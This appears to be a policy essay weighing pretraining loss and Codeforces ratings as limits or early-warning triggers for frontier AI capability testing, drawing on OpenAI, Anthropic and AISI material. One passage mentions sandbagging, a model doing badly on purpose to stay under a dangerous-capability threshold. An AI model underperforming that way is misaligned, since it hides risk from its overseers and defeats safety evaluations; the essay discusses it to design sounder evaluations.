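The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

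Pachocki published these figures with the proposal, under which AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, despite the competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief notes that neither their essay nor Pachocki's provided for outside checks.

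*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called perplexity a good candidate to be one of several tracking measures. It also quoted a METR staff member who thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's loss figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Developers can change it by adjusting how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement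 learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

The first drawback doesn't apply to ratings. The table combines Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models with their Codeforces ratings:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Codeforces rating |
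|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 808 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 1673 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2724 |

The loss barely moved while the rating rose by 1,916 points. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, much lower than o3's, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index. A limit set between the two models' losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best models. If leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

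The objection about gaming applies with more force to ratings. A rating limit would give developers a reason to choose test conditions that lower their ratings instead of raising them, and they have many conditions to choose from. The rough estimates for o3 were 2830 with ten well-chosen programs per problem and 2110 with one program picked at random. A company facing a limit of 2500 could stay under it without changing the model by reporting the second figure.

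An independent organiser could prevent this by fixing the rules for everyone, but a model might still do badly on purpose. OpenAI's framework calls this *sandbagging* and lists it as a subject for further research. It is a bigger worry when a rating is used to check a dangerous-capability threshold than when it is used for advertising, because a company that wants a high score will work hard to get its model's best performance.

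A limit on contest ratings would also push developers towards abilities that contests do not test, just as a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning. Codeforces ratings could be easier to compare across companies than loss, since every company can measure its models against the same people, but the companies would also have to use the same contests and rules, which so far they have not. Loss can keep falling long after a model has beaten every human, whereas a rating based on human opponents cannot keep rising in the same way.

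### Ratings as a trigger for fuller tests

Developers might still use a rating as an early warning that they should run fuller tests. The rating would only need to rise at around the same time as the dangerous ability. Some evidence suggests it would. The Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's models rose along with their scores on practical software problems, and better reasoning probably helps with hacking too. Live contests would provide the best signal, because developers do not choose the problems or the rules.

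Both companies' policies allow for such a signal. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to supplement its AI research threshold with "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that require less demanding safeguards. OpenAI plans to use quick tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and to check those tests with occasional deeper ones.

The best argument for an early warning is that a good test takes time to build. Developers have little reason to wait for a signal before running a test that already exists, since 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median cost. But AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. If ratings rise 52 points a month, a signal to start building such a test would have to come about 260 points below the level that causes concern, or about 440 points below it with the margin for random error worked out above.

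Measuring a dangerous ability directly gives better warning than ratings do, but even direct measurements can lag behind. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's estimates of models' time horizons on hacking tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year, and newer models then surpassed those projections too. Since projections based on hacking tasks became outdated this quickly, it would be risky to rely on trends in programming contests instead.

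Early tests of the ability itself did give some warning of the Zero Energy result. In August 2026, more than three months before AISI published its results, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had performed so well in preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

A trigger based on contest ratings could miss some dangers. It would not fire if a model became much better at helping a novice with biology but no better at programming. It could also miss a model with one narrow skill. The program that beat KataGo had only a beginner's rank in ordinary Go, so a developer who tested only highly rated systems would have ignored it. A model trained for one kind of attack might likewise be mediocre at contest problems. And once models win every contest, as OpenAI's system did at AtCoder, the trigger cannot detect further improvement.

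False alarms are a smaller problem, but they would be common. A model can gain points because it has seen the answers in training, which does not make it more dangerous. It can also gain them by choosing better among the programs it writes, which added 407 points to the o1-ioi system's Codeforces rating. An alarm caused by better selection would not be entirely false, because an attacker who can check whether an attempt worked may be able to use the same method.

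Suppose 5 of every 100 new models cross a dangerous threshold, and a rating trigger flags 4 of them along with 30 of the other 95. The developer then has to test 34 models instead of 100, though only about one in eight of those has crossed the threshold. But one in five dangerous models gets no further test. That miss rate might be acceptable for ordinary software faults, but hardly for the harms these frameworks address, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

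Developers can avoid that drawback by using ratings only to decide when to add testing. A high or fast-rising rating would be a reason to build harder tests or bring in outside evaluators sooner, but every new model would still go through the standard tests for hacking and biology. Developers would also need to repeat those tests when they give an existing model new tools or more test-time compute, because either change can add dangerous abilities even if the system never enters another contest.
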